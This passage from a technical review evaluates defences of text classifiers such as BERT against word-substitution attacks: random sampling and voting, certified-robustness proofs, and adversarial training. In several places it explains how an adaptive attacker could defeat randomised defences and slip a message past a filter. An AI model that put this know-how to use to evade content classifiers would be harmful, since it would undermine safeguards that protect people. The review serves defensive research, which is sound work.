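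They tested the defence on IMDB, Yelp and AG News against TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger and PWWS. The three classifiers were BERT, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in order) and a CNN, which looks at runs of three to five words. They argue that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical queries, so their attacker works on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the finished text. In the first experiment the private copy had no defence, so the results measure restored accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial examples.

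TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews from 91.3 to 1 per cent, and voting over samples of words raised it to 74.4 per cent. The same method raised accuracy under attack from 18.7 to 75.5 per cent on AG News and from 5.9 to 69.9 per cent on Yelp. Across all the classifiers, datasets and attacks, the attacker's success rate against word sampling was between 13 and 36 per cent.

Sampling words lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text considerably, by 4.5 points on IMDB, 5.1 on AG News and 6.5 on Yelp. Its accuracy without the defence was suspiciously high on AG News (99.6 per cent) and Yelp (100 per cent). BERT usually gets about 94.5 per cent of AG News right, so the 1,000 items were probably not an ordinary random sample, and the loss on ordinary news might differ.

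On the long IMDB reviews, sampling whole sentences instead of words raised BERT's accuracy on altered text by about 7 points on average, and clean accuracy did not fall. BERT uses context, which is lost when single words are sampled. Short news items have too few sentences to sample from. Under TextFooler, sampling sentences raised the CNN's accuracy on these items from 0.4 to only 13.2 per cent, while sampling words raised it to 77.3 per cent. Rusert and Srinivasan did not test anything shorter than AG News. Each copy of a nine-word comment would contain only about three words.

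Most of the votes that restored the correct label in the table above must have come from copies that still contained some of the attacker's words. The attacks changed about 10 per cent of the words, or four in a 44-word item. At a sampling rate of 30 per cent, only 23 per cent of copies of that item would contain none of the changed words. For an IMDB review with 13 of its 215 words changed, the figure would be below 1 per cent.

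A more likely explanation is that adversarial examples are fragile. A greedy attack stops as soon as the label flips, so the wrong label often depends on nearly every change, as it did in Mosca's review of "the worst trash". A copy that keeps 30 per cent of the words will almost always lose some of the changes, though rarely all of them. If this is right, the defence depends on attackers stopping early, and an attacker who continued until the classifier gave the wrong label a high probability would probably do much better against it.

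### An attacker who knows about the sampling

In a second experiment, Rusert and Srinivasan gave the attacker a private copy of the classifier with Sample Shielding switched on. Each of the attacker's queries now needed 30 classifications, so they reduced the test to 100 texts per dataset. When the attack had finished, the website drew 30 new samples of the altered text and voted again. They also recorded how the private copy had labelled the same kind of finished text. The results for BERT are:

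| Attack | IMDB: attacker's copy | IMDB: website | AG News: attacker's copy | AG News: website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 85% | 88% | 88% |
| TextFooler | 18% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BERT-Attack | 31% | 80% | 38% | 82% |
| TextBugger | 34% | 84% | 55% | 83% |
| PWWS | 26% | 82% | 64% | 85% |

The gap between the columns comes from chance in the vote. An attack on a randomised classifier stops as soon as one vote gives the wrong label, which may happen by chance. When the website then draws new samples, the vote usually gives the correct label again. When Rusert and Srinivasan repeated the vote 100 times on the altered IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy never fell below 75 per cent.

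They report that an attacker who knows about the defence succeeds at most 10 per cent of the time, with one exception of 15 per cent. But an attacker who did not know about it succeeded more often. Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler's success rate was 19 per cent without knowledge of the defence and 6 per cent with it. An informed attacker can always run the simpler attack, so knowing about the defence can't make it weaker. The 6 per cent figure shows that the random votes misled this particular search. The 19 per cent figure is a better guide to BERT's protection, and a properly adapted attack might exceed it.

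In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the protection from random masking comes from misleading the attacker. They masked one random word in each copy and varied the number of copies. The attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time with one copy, 98 per cent with 5 and 100 per cent with 50. Masking four words in each copy lowered the success rate, but it still rose from 65 per cent with one copy to 83 per cent with 50.

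On a fixed adversarial set, extra copies usually help because they reduce the effect of chance on the vote. In a live attack, they also make the attacker's measurements more reliable. Moon and colleagues conclude that the masking mostly obscured the attacker's view of the classifier and did little to make the classifier robust. Rusert and Srinivasan did not test Sample Shielding against the obvious next attacks, in which the attacker runs several hundred copies per query or keeps a text only if it wins several separate votes.

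### RS&V: random synonyms

Dropping words loses information, so Wang and colleagues replace them instead. Their method, randomised substitution and vote (RS&V), is the detector with a built-in correction mentioned earlier. It works as follows:

1. Build a synonym set for each word from WordNet and up to six neighbours in a table of word vectors. Leave the most frequent 2 per cent of words alone.
2. Make 25 copies. In each, replace 80 per cent of the words in IMDB reviews, or 60 per cent in shorter texts, with random members of their synonym sets.
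3. Add up the classifier's scores over the copies and take the label with the highest total.
4. If that label differs from the label of the text as received, flag the text. Return the label from the copies either way.

The copies can be close to nonsense. In a news item about a flaw in web browsers, TextFooler changed "browsing" to "searches" and "flaw" to "weakness", among other words, and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news. One of the RS&V copies contained the phrase "blue users at risk" because the program had replaced "puts" with "blue". None of the copies shown restored the original wording, but together they returned the item to science and technology with 93.6 per cent confidence.

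Before settling on synonyms, Wang and colleagues tried replacing words with an unknown-word marker. With 40 per cent of the words replaced, a CNN correctly labelled over 90 per cent of clean news items and half of the adversarial ones. Synonyms did better on both, presumably because they keep most of the meaning while breaking up the attacker's combination of words.

On fixed adversarial sets from five attacks, RS&V raised BERT's average accuracy from 14.6 to 88.7 per cent on IMDB and from 15.5 to 69.5 per cent on questions from Yahoo Answers, where clean accuracy was only 76.7 per cent. Accuracy on clean text fell by at most 0.9 points for any classifier and dataset, and RoBERTa gained 1.3 points on the Yahoo questions. RS&V balances robustness and clean accuracy much better than sampling 30 per cent of the words does, but it needs a good source of synonyms and has no substitutes for misspelled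 words missing from its lists.

Wang and colleagues also ran live attacks on the AG News CNN defended by RS&V. The CNN kept between 81.4 and 89.4 per cent accuracy, depending on the attack, compared with 42.7 to 50.9 per cent when defended by FGWS, which replaces rare words. They left DISP out of this test because attacking it would have taken too much computing time. An attacker can get round FGWS by choosing common words, but has no similarly simple way around random synonyms.

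The live results for RS&V were within 4 points of those on the fixed set, and one was slightly better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the randomness, which makes it harder for the attacker to find good replacements. The experiment by Moon and colleagues makes that explanation less reassuring. Scores added over 25 copies are steadier than a single random answer, which counts in favour of RS&V, but the attacks were standard ones that did not repeat queries to average out the noise.

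### LRSM and WVVM

*Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks*, the 2025 paper on IMDB and Yelp reviews, drops the requirement that a replacement mean roughly the same as the original. Its first method, LRSM, builds a lexicon from the classifiers' training data. In each copy, every word except stop words (such as "the") has a 33% chance of being replaced with a random word from the lexicon. "This film offers many delights and surprises" might become "This film offers many cameras and surprises" in one copy and "This waiter offers many delights and surprises" in another. LRSM averages the predictions for nine copies. Fewer than five gave too little variety, and using up to 15 brought little further gain.

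The first design mainly replaced the words that most influenced the label, on the assumption that an attacker would be most likely to target them. Results improved steadily as this preference was weakened, and were best when every word was equally likely to be replaced.

LRSM's restored accuracy averaged 83.7 per cent over three attacks (PWWS, TextFooler and BAE), three classifiers and both datasets. RS&V averaged 75.7 per cent and FGWS 70.3, although both did better than LRSM on Yelp. LRSM leaves each of the attacker's words in place with a probability of about two-thirds, so a copy of a review with 13 changed words still contains eight or nine of them on average. It must therefore depend even more than Sample Shielding on the attack failing when a few words disappear.

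The second method, WVVM, runs FGWS, RS&V and LRSM on the same text and passes their three answers to a small trained classifier, which chooses the final label. The paper compares three types of classifier for this step. A support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two labels, had the highest average restored accuracy, at 93.17 per cent. Logistic regression reached 91.66 per cent, and a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, reached 90.77 per cent. In most cases, WVVM's restored accuracy was higher than the undefended classifier's accuracy before any attack.

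### How restored accuracy can exceed original accuracy

With LRSM, the LSTM for IMDB reached 86 per cent accuracy, above its original 83.4 per cent. Undoing attacks could at best restore the original accuracy, so LRSM must have corrected at least 26 of the 166 reviews in every 1,000 that the LSTM had originally mislabelled.

Such corrections are easy to get on a fixed adversarial set with two labels, because almost every answer starts out wrong and changing a wrong answer makes it right. Most answers on ordinary reviews start out right, so changing one usually introduces an error.

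The paper's precision and recall give a rough idea of what happened to unaltered reviews. LRSM's averages were 82.45 and 83.6 per cent. If the test contained as many unaltered reviews as altered ones, the false-alarm rate F follows from the precision P and the detection rate T:

F = T × (1 − P) / P = 0.836 × 0.1755 / 0.8245 ≈ 0.18.

So LRSM would have treated about 18 per cent of unaltered reviews as adversarial. The same calculation gives about 23 per cent for WVVM's support vector classifier. LRSM does not flag adversarial reviews separately, so it presumably gave those reviews a different label. If the classifier had originally labelled 92 per cent of unaltered reviews correctly, changing 18 labels in every hundred would leave between 74 and 90 per cent correct, depending on how many of the changes corrected mistakes. These figures are inferred from averages, and a direct measurement of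 accuracy on unaltered reviews could overturn them. But the defences probably made the classifiers worse on unaltered reviews, even though they appeared to raise accuracy above its original level.

Training on the same three attacks gives WVVM a further advantage, since its combiner could learn, for example, which defence is more reliable when they disagree after a TextFooler attack. Results from Sample Shielding help estimate how much such training adds. Rusert and Srinivasan replaced the majority vote with a small network and trained it once on clean reviews only and once on clean and altered ones. Over 16 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, the second version scored about 5 points higher on average, and 12 points higher in the best case. If WVVM's combiner gained as much, that would account for about half of its 9.5-point lead over LRSM. Leaving one attack out of the training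 data, as TextShield did, would show how much it gained.

### The cost in classifier runs

Every copy needs its own run of the classifier. LRSM needs nine runs per text, RS&V needs 26 (25 copies and the text as received) and Sample Shielding needs 100. WVVM would need about 35 if it used RS&V with 25 copies. In the RTD-Guard tests, one run of BERT over 2,444 news items took 8.9 seconds. At that speed LRSM would take about 80 seconds for the whole set and RS&V nearly four minutes, compared with 35 seconds for RTD-Guard. Sample Shielding would take up to 15 minutes, though its copies are less than a third of the normal length and should run faster. A defender with enough hardware can classify the copies at the same time, which shortens the wait for each text but doesn't reduce the total computation.

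Moon and colleagues reduce the computation by voting in two stages. Their system, RSMI, starts with five predictions and makes 50 more only if the first five do not settle the label. It also adds noise inside the network and masks influential words, so it requires retraining and access to the weights. RSMI took 3.5 times as long per text as an undefended classifier.

An attacker who runs a private copy of the defence must also run the classifier on every altered copy of the text. TextFooler needed about 357 queries per news item against undefended BERT. At 30 copies per query, that would mean 10,710 runs, or around 39 seconds at the speed above. This slows down researchers who want to attack thousands of texts, but it would hardly deter someone who wants to get a single message past a filter.

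## Proofs that no allowed edit changes the label

A defence can withstand every attack that researchers have tried and still fail against the next one. A certificate rules this out for one text and one stated set of edits. It is a proof that the classifier gives the correct label to the text and to every altered version in the set. If S(x) is the set of versions of text x that the rules allow, and y is the correct label, the proof has to show that

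F(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

The rules usually give each word a set of synonyms and let the attacker replace any number of words. This produces too many versions of a text to check one by one. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) puts the median number for an IMDB film review at 10³¹ under its rules. Researchers therefore calculate a limit on the worst possible outcome. If the label stays the same even at that limit, the text counts as certified. If it doesn't, the text may still be safe, because the limit may be too pessimistic.

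Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for the stated edits, while accuracy under attack depends on which attacks the researchers tried. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used TextFooler to cut an undefended BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 91 to 20.1 per cent. With their defence, they certified 87.35 per cent of the reviews. No existing or future attack that keeps to their synonym table can push accuracy on this set of reviews below that figure.

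### Carrying ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range. Suppose the synonym set for "delights" also contains "joys" and "pleasures", and the classifier represents each word by two numbers, a and b, whose values here are invented. Real classifiers use hundreds of numbers per word.

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| delights | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
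| joys | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| pleasures | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A score above zero means "positive". The proof takes three steps.

1. Find the ranges for the input. Whichever word the attacker picks, a lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and b between 0.1 and 0.4.
2. Carry the ranges through the layer. Its first unit computes 2a − b, which is at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and at most 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Its second unit computes 3b − a, which lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The layer turns negative values into zero, so the second range becomes 0 to 0.6.
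3. Find the lowest possible output. The score is the first unit minus the second, minus a constant of 0.1. It can't be lower than 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the label is safe.

The lowest true score is 0.4, for "joys". The calculated limit is lower because the ranges allow combinations that no word has, such as the a value of "pleasures" with the b value of "joys". With a constant of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the limit would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, although all three words would still score at least 0.2.

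Each word in a review gets its own ranges, and a single pass through the network covers all 10³¹ versions of the review. Jia and colleagues worked out the rules for computing ranges through the operations that language networks use. For a product of two uncertain numbers, for example, they multiply each end of one range by each end of the other and keep the smallest and largest results.

In an ordinary network the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, so Jia and colleagues train the network to keep them narrow. Training minimises

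(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the worst-case loss,

where the loss measures how wrong the output is and κ sets the balance. They start with tiny ranges and widen them as training goes on. The network also learns to rearrange its word vectors so that the ranges fit each synonym set closely. When an attacker chose the substitutions on IMDB, the resulting networks scored 75 per cent, compared with 8 per cent after normal training and 35 per cent after training on altered copies. On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 75, 41 and 71 per cent. The attacker could change only one of the two sentences there, which probably left fewer combinations for the altered copies to miss.

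The narrow ranges reduce accuracy on ordinary text. In tests by Bouri and Saoud, interval training lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 89.7 to 81.7 per cent for a CNN, and from 89.1 to 77.6 per cent for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) developed the same approach in parallel and applied it to changed letters as well as synonyms.

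Interval bounds are harder to use on deep networks, because the ranges widen exponentially from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable result from them with BERT. Its method, CISS, uses interval bounds only in part of the network and certifies the rest by random voting. The paper reports certified figures of 76.45 per cent on IMDB and 90.58 per cent on Yelp.

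### Limiting how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud's growth bound matrix (GBM) limits the slope of the network. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the fastest that output i can change when input number j changes, anywhere in the allowed range of inputs. If an attacker's substitution changes input number j by δⱼ, then

|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

In the invented layer above, the first unit computes 2a − b, so its two limits are 2 and 1. Replacing "delights" with "pleasures" lowers a by 0.3 and b by 0.1. The bound allows a change of 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7. The unit's output falls by only 0.5, from 1.6 to 1.1, because lowering b offsets part of the effect of lowering a, and the bound ignores the signs of the changes.

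Training adds the sum of all the entries in M to the loss, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. On IMDB, this roughly halved the sum for a BiLSTM, from 96.5 to 45.3. One pass through the training data took 25 seconds with GBM, compared with nearly five minutes with interval bounds.

The successor, S-GBT, also limits curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes. If Tᵢⱼₖ is the limit on the second derivative, the bound becomes

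|Fᵢ(x′) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

Adding the second sum can't tighten the certificates for a given network, because the first sum is already a valid bound and the second can only increase it. Bouri and colleagues say that their method gives tighter certificates, but any benefit has to come from training, if penalising curvature produces a steadier network.

The published results seem to show a large benefit, but the two papers calculate their percentages differently. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had labelled correctly, which explains S-GBT's implausible 90.7 per cent on Yahoo questions. Multiplying such a figure by the network's clean accuracy converts it to a share of all texts. The table gives the converted figures for the PWWS attack.

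| Test | No defence: clean | GBM: clean | GBM: PWWS | S-GBT: clean | S-GBT: PWWS, as published | S-GBT: PWWS, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 89.7% | 90.2% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.1% | 89.6% | 76.8% | 88.4% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| CNN, Yahoo | 72.6% | 72.8% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo | 74.7% | 73.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 88.0% | 58.4% |

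If the GBM figures cover all sampled texts, as the 2025 definition suggests, the older method did better in every row. It also did better under the other two attacks. S-GBT lost 8 to 10 points of clean accuracy in three of the four tests, while GBM lost at most 1.7.

Neither paper counts the texts for which its bound proves the label, so these are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies. For the BiLSTM, S-GBT limits only the last step in each direction, although an attacker can change any word. GBM is better described as a promising training method with a penalty derived from a proof. Its success also varies with the network, and accuracy under PWWS on IMDB was only 49.4 per cent with S4, a newer design for long sequences.

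### SAFER: a vote that can't change much

Randomised smoothing has a classifier label many randomly altered copies of a text, and certifies the most common label. The proof depends only on the share of copies that get each label, so it works for any classifier, including deep ones such as BERT.

SAFER gives each word a synonym set and a larger perturbation set. The synonym set contains the replacements the attacker may use. The defender draws at random from the perturbation set when making copies of the text. Ye and colleagues build the perturbation set by following chains of synonyms from the original word and keeping the K nearest words, normally 100.

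If the attacker replaces a word, the copies draw from the new word's perturbation set instead of the old one. The two sets overlap, so most draws could have come from either. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's set and the set of any of its synonyms, as a share of the set's size. If the attacker may change R words, no label's share of the vote can change by more than

D = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

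taking the R words with the smallest overlaps. The label is certain to survive if it leads the runner-up by more than 2D, since the attacker could at worst take D from one and give D to the other. With three replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, D is about 0.23. A vote of 80 to 20 per cent would be safe, and a vote of 70 to 30 would not.

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word, which at first looks impossible to certify for a review of 215 words. It works because many overlaps are complete. If a chain of synonyms has no more than K words, all its members share one perturbation set and exchanging them has no effect on the vote. A larger K therefore makes the vote steadier, but the copies stray further from the original text. For a CNN on IMDB the results were:

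| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

With K at 1,000, SAFER could certify nearly every review that it labelled correctly, but it labelled a third of the reviews wrongly. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* attributes these errors to the chains, which link many unrelated words. In that paper's tests, gaining some robustness lowered SAFER's clean accuracy from 96 to 82 per cent.

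At its best setting, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 81.2 per cent on film reviews, slightly above the 79.7 per cent for interval bounds with the same kind of network. SAFER gained more from being able to use BERT, which raised its certified accuracy to 87.35 per cent. On Amazon product reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9 per cent of texts and interval bounds 14.0 per cent, so a method that covers most film reviews may cover few texts of another kind.

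### Five changed words out of 44

RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them. According to *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), it masks 90 per cent of the words in an AG News item, a rate its developers chose from their certification experiments. This leaves about four visible words in each masked copy of a 44-word item.

The certificate follows from h, the chance that a copy contains none of the changed words. If we make copies of the original and altered texts, keeping the same positions in both, the two versions of a copy are identical whenever it contains none of the changed words, and the classifier gives them the same label. Only the other copies, a share of 1 − h, can get different labels. If the correct label had a share p of the votes on the original text, it has at least p − (1 − h) on the altered one, and it wins if that is more than half.

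Suppose that 90 per cent of the copies vote for the correct label.

| Words changed | Copies that could vote differently | Votes certain to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 50.6% |
| 6 | 45.6% | 44.4% |

The simple bound certifies up to five changed words, and even a unanimous vote would certify only six. If each copy kept 13 words, the 30 per cent that Sample Shielding uses, a unanimous vote would certify only one changed word. This is why RanMASK has to hide so much of the text, which lowers clean accuracy on AG News by 2.8 points.

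The usual attacks change more than five words. At their typical rates against undefended BERT, TextFooler would change nearly ten words out of 44 and BERT-Attack about seven. But the bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a changed word flips the label of every copy containing it. *RobustMask* (2025), which uses the same idea to protect search rankings, points out that a few of the attacker's words are usually not enough to fool a classifier.

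The guarantee also applies in reverse. If the vote on a suspicious text certifies five words, any original that differs from it by at most five words would have received the same label. Unlike most of the protection that Moon and colleagues measured, the guarantee doesn't depend on confusing the attacker, and it holds even if the attacker knows the exact vote shares.

### How many copies a proof needs

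A defender never knows the exact vote shares. A 44-word text has 135,751 possible copies with four words each, and a longer text has far more, so the defender estimates the share from a sample. The proof must use a cautious lower limit on that estimate.

If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the label, the true share is at least about 88.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Subtracting 39.4 leaves 48.9, which is below half, so the defender can no longer certify the label against changes to five words, only four. To certify five at the same vote share, the defender would need more than 7,000 copies, or over 25,000 for 99.9 per cent confidence. The result is a proof with a small, known chance of being wrong. It also describes the vote over all possible copies, so a system that draws only 25 in daily use may still occasionally return another label.

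*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) draws 100,000 copies of each text for 99.9 per cent confidence. At the speed of BERT in the RTD-Guard tests, that would take about six minutes per text and two days for the 500 texts in its test sample. This is practical for research and for a few important documents, but hardly for a mail filter.

### Text-CRS: insertion, deletion and reordering

SAFER and RanMASK assume that the attacked text has the same number of words as the original, in the same order. One inserted word moves all the later words along, and the comparison position by position breaks down. Text-CRS uses a different kind of randomness for each kind of edit:

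- For synonyms, the program replaces words at random but prefers the closest ones. "Excellent" is a more likely replacement for "good" than "admirable".
- For reordering, it shuffles the words, either within groups or across the whole text.
- For deletion, it shuffles the text and deletes each word with a fixed probability.
- For insertion, it shuffles the text and adds random noise to the word vectors.

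Each method gives a radius, the largest change that the certificate covers, in its own unit. The radius for deletion is a number of words. For synonyms, a radius of 200 in a 50-word text means that the attacker can replace every word with any of its four closest synonyms. The radius for insertion is a distance between word vectors,

(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 90 and 10 per cent and the strongest noise that Zhang and colleagues used for BERT, 1.5, the radius is 1.9.

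The table gives BERT's best certified accuracy across three noise levels. The clean accuracy is that of an undefended BERT on the whole test set.

| Dataset | Clean, undefended | SAFER: synonyms | Text-CRS: synonyms | Text-CRS: reordering | Text-CRS: insertion | Text-CRS: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
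| IMDB | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

These figures are surprisingly close to clean accuracy, and some exceed it. They are given without a radius and apparently include every correctly labelled text with a certificate of any size. Zhang and colleagues show separately that certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero. The weakest noise usually gives the highest accuracy, but a large radius requires stronger noise.

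The radius for insertion is hard to relate to actual word choices, and its coverage is modest. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between words and their neighbours. A radius of 2 covers about 53 per cent of insertions if the new word comes from the five nearest neighbours, and about 11 per cent if it comes from the fifty nearest. The guarantee would mostly not cover insertions of unrelated words.

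Reordering is easier to certify. At the strongest setting, the program shuffles the entire text, so the original word order doesn't affect the vote. BERT still reached 94.4 per cent certified accuracy on AG News at this setting, which suggests that it hardly needs word order to recognise a topic.

Text-CRS also claims an average certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent over five attacks, "a 64% improvement" over earlier methods. This figure is in percentage points and counts SAFER's certified accuracy as zero for the four attacks it was not designed to cover. Against TextFooler, the only attack for which both methods can certify accuracy, Text-CRS scored 88.0 per cent and SAFER 86.5.

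### CluCERT and large language models

A company that classifies texts by prompting a commercial language model can't retrain the model or see its weights, but it can have the model label many altered copies of a text and take the majority label. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to certify ChatGPT-3.5. A language model first ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them. The program then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text with some words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group. ChatGPT labels the remaining copies, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

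The average certified radius was 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2, whose texts are shorter. On the same shortened texts, RanMASK reached 2.78 and 1.24, and SelfDenoise, which uses a language model to fill in the masked words, reached 3.08 and 1.38. The radius covers only changes to the shortened text. It varied a lot between news items, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 words.

CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because looking up a synonym is faster than asking a language model for one. Classification still takes up to 1,000 calls per text. CluCERT sampled 2,000 texts from each dataset, so each dataset could require two million calls.

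CluCERT's certificates are also weaker than a strict proof. They multiply the share of copies that could vote differently by a factor γ, because some of those copies already voted against the label, so changing them can't lower its share. If a label has 95 per cent of the votes and six of 44 words are changed, the simple bound without γ leaves it 49.4 per cent, too little to certify. Setting γ to 0.95 raises that to 51.7 per cent, which is enough. Wang and colleagues set γ roughly equal to the label's overall share, which assumes that copies containing the changed words vote like any others. But attackers choose words that affect the label. Copies of the review from the first section that contain "delights" would vote "positive" more often than the average copy, so the true γ would be higher and the certified radius too large.

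The proof has a second gap. It requires that a copy containing none of the changed words come out the same whether it is made from the original or the altered text. That holds if the program replaces the hidden words without looking at them. But CluCERT appears to replace each hidden word with one of that word's synonyms, which could differ between the two texts.

### Edits outside the set and synonyms with the wrong meaning

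A certificate for synonyms does not cover a misspelling, an inserted sentence or a synonym missing from the defender's list. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym set, although attackers can use other words. Ye and colleagues left words outside the set to future work. They suggest adding an "unknown word" entry to every synonym set as a simple fix, though this would enlarge the set of edits the proof must cover.

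A larger set of allowed edits will include some that change the correct label. If the set for "funny" includes "laughable", the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives praise and ridicule the same label. Jia and colleagues try to prevent this by taking only the eight nearest words from a table that keeps antonyms apart, and by using a language model to reject replacements that sound wrong in the sentence. Even so, slight changes to every word in a review can change its meaning.

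Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to check whether successful adversarial texts kept the meaning of the originals. On average, it judged that 73 per cent did, but the figure was only 58 per cent for news items that TextFooler had altered. ChatGPT's judgements can be mistaken, but if they are roughly right, a classifier that kept its label for all of those news items would sometimes be wrong.

The masking certificate goes furthest in this direction because it allows any replacement. Replacing two words turns "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This film offers many horrors and bores". A classifier certified against the replacement of any two words would have to label both reviews positive. CluCERT also reports an average radius of 1.16 words on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Changing "three apples" to "four apples" is a one-word edit, but a model that kept its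 original answer would get the new problem wrong.

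## Retraining the classifier on altered texts

A vote over altered copies can take 100 classifier runs per text, and a certificate can take thousands. A retrained classifier needs only one run, because the protection is in its weights. For anyone who owns a classifier, it therefore makes sense to compare a defensive layer with retraining as well as with no defence.

### Adding adversarial examples to the training data

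Jin and colleagues tried adversarial data augmentation with BERT. In this method, the owner attacks the training texts, gives each successful adversarial example its correct label, and retrains the classifier on the original and altered texts together. For the film review in the first section, this would add "This film offers many revels and astonishments" with the label "positive". The word-count classifier would then learn positive weights for "revels" and "astonishments". An attacker could still use "enchantments" if that word never occurred in the training data.

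Augmentation covers very few of the possible edits. If an attacker may change any five words of a 44-word news item and has 50 replacements for each, there are about 340 trillion altered versions, and augmentation typically adds one of them to the training data. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text. In the 2021 comparison by Li and colleagues, augmentation nearly doubled accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB but added only 1.6 points under BERT-Attack.

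Making adversarial examples is also slow. TextFooler needs about 357 queries per news item, so attacking 100,000 items would take about 36 hours at the speed BERT ran in the RTD-Guard tests.

Retraining on badly made examples can harm a classifier. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, retrained one version of an LSTM for short Yelp reviews on examples from TextFooler and another on examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradient to choose replacement words. They trained a third version together with a generator, a network that rewrites reviews to fool the classifier, so that the altered texts kept changing during training. They then attacked each version, and the table gives the resulting accuracies. TYC is another gradient-based attack.

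| Version | Clean | Under TYC | Under HotFlip | Under TextFooler | Under generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 96.8% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Retrained on HotFlip examples | 96.6% | 69.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 83.2% |
| Retrained on TextFooler examples | 96.9% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 74.5% | 86.3% |
| Trained together with generator | 97.2% | 76.0% | 97.1% | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Training on HotFlip examples made the classifier 14 points worse against HotFlip. Xu and colleagues suspect that the examples were too poor. In one of them, HotFlip had replaced "hard" with "ginko". Training on TextFooler examples helped against HotFlip and the generator but improved the classifier by less than a point against TextFooler, which could look for new substitutions that fooled the retrained classifier.

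Retraining doesn't always protect best against the attack that supplied the examples. The kind of edit an attack makes seems to matter more than the specific attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score texts, including rerankers, which put search results in order. Training against word swaps did not reliably protect these models from attackers who insert content. Training on inserted content gave the clearest protection against insertions, but usually transferred less well to word swaps. Training on paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects.

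### Training on shifted word vectors

Adversarial training on word vectors avoids the slow search for replacement words by shifting the vectors directly. The aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ],

where X holds the word vectors of a text, y is the correct label, δ is the shift, ε is the greatest length the shift may have, and L is the loss. The inner part finds the most harmful shift for each text. The outer part adjusts the classifier's weights, θ, to reduce the loss at that shift.

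No formula gives the worst shift for a deep network, so the program approaches it in steps:

1. Start with a shift of zero or a small random one.
2. Compute the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move a fixed distance α in that direction: δ_new = δ + α × g/‖g‖.
4. If the shift is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights.

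Suppose a classifier represents "delights" by a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and its score is 2a − b, or 1.6. A score above zero gives the label "positive". With α at 0.1, each update lowers the score by about 0.22. If ε is 0.15, step 4 cuts the shift back from the second round on, and the score never falls below 1.26. Without a limit, the eighth round takes the score below zero, which produces an error that training can correct.

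This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. FreeLB, a variant, adds up the weight gradients from all the rounds before making one update, so the classifier also learns from the intermediate shifts.

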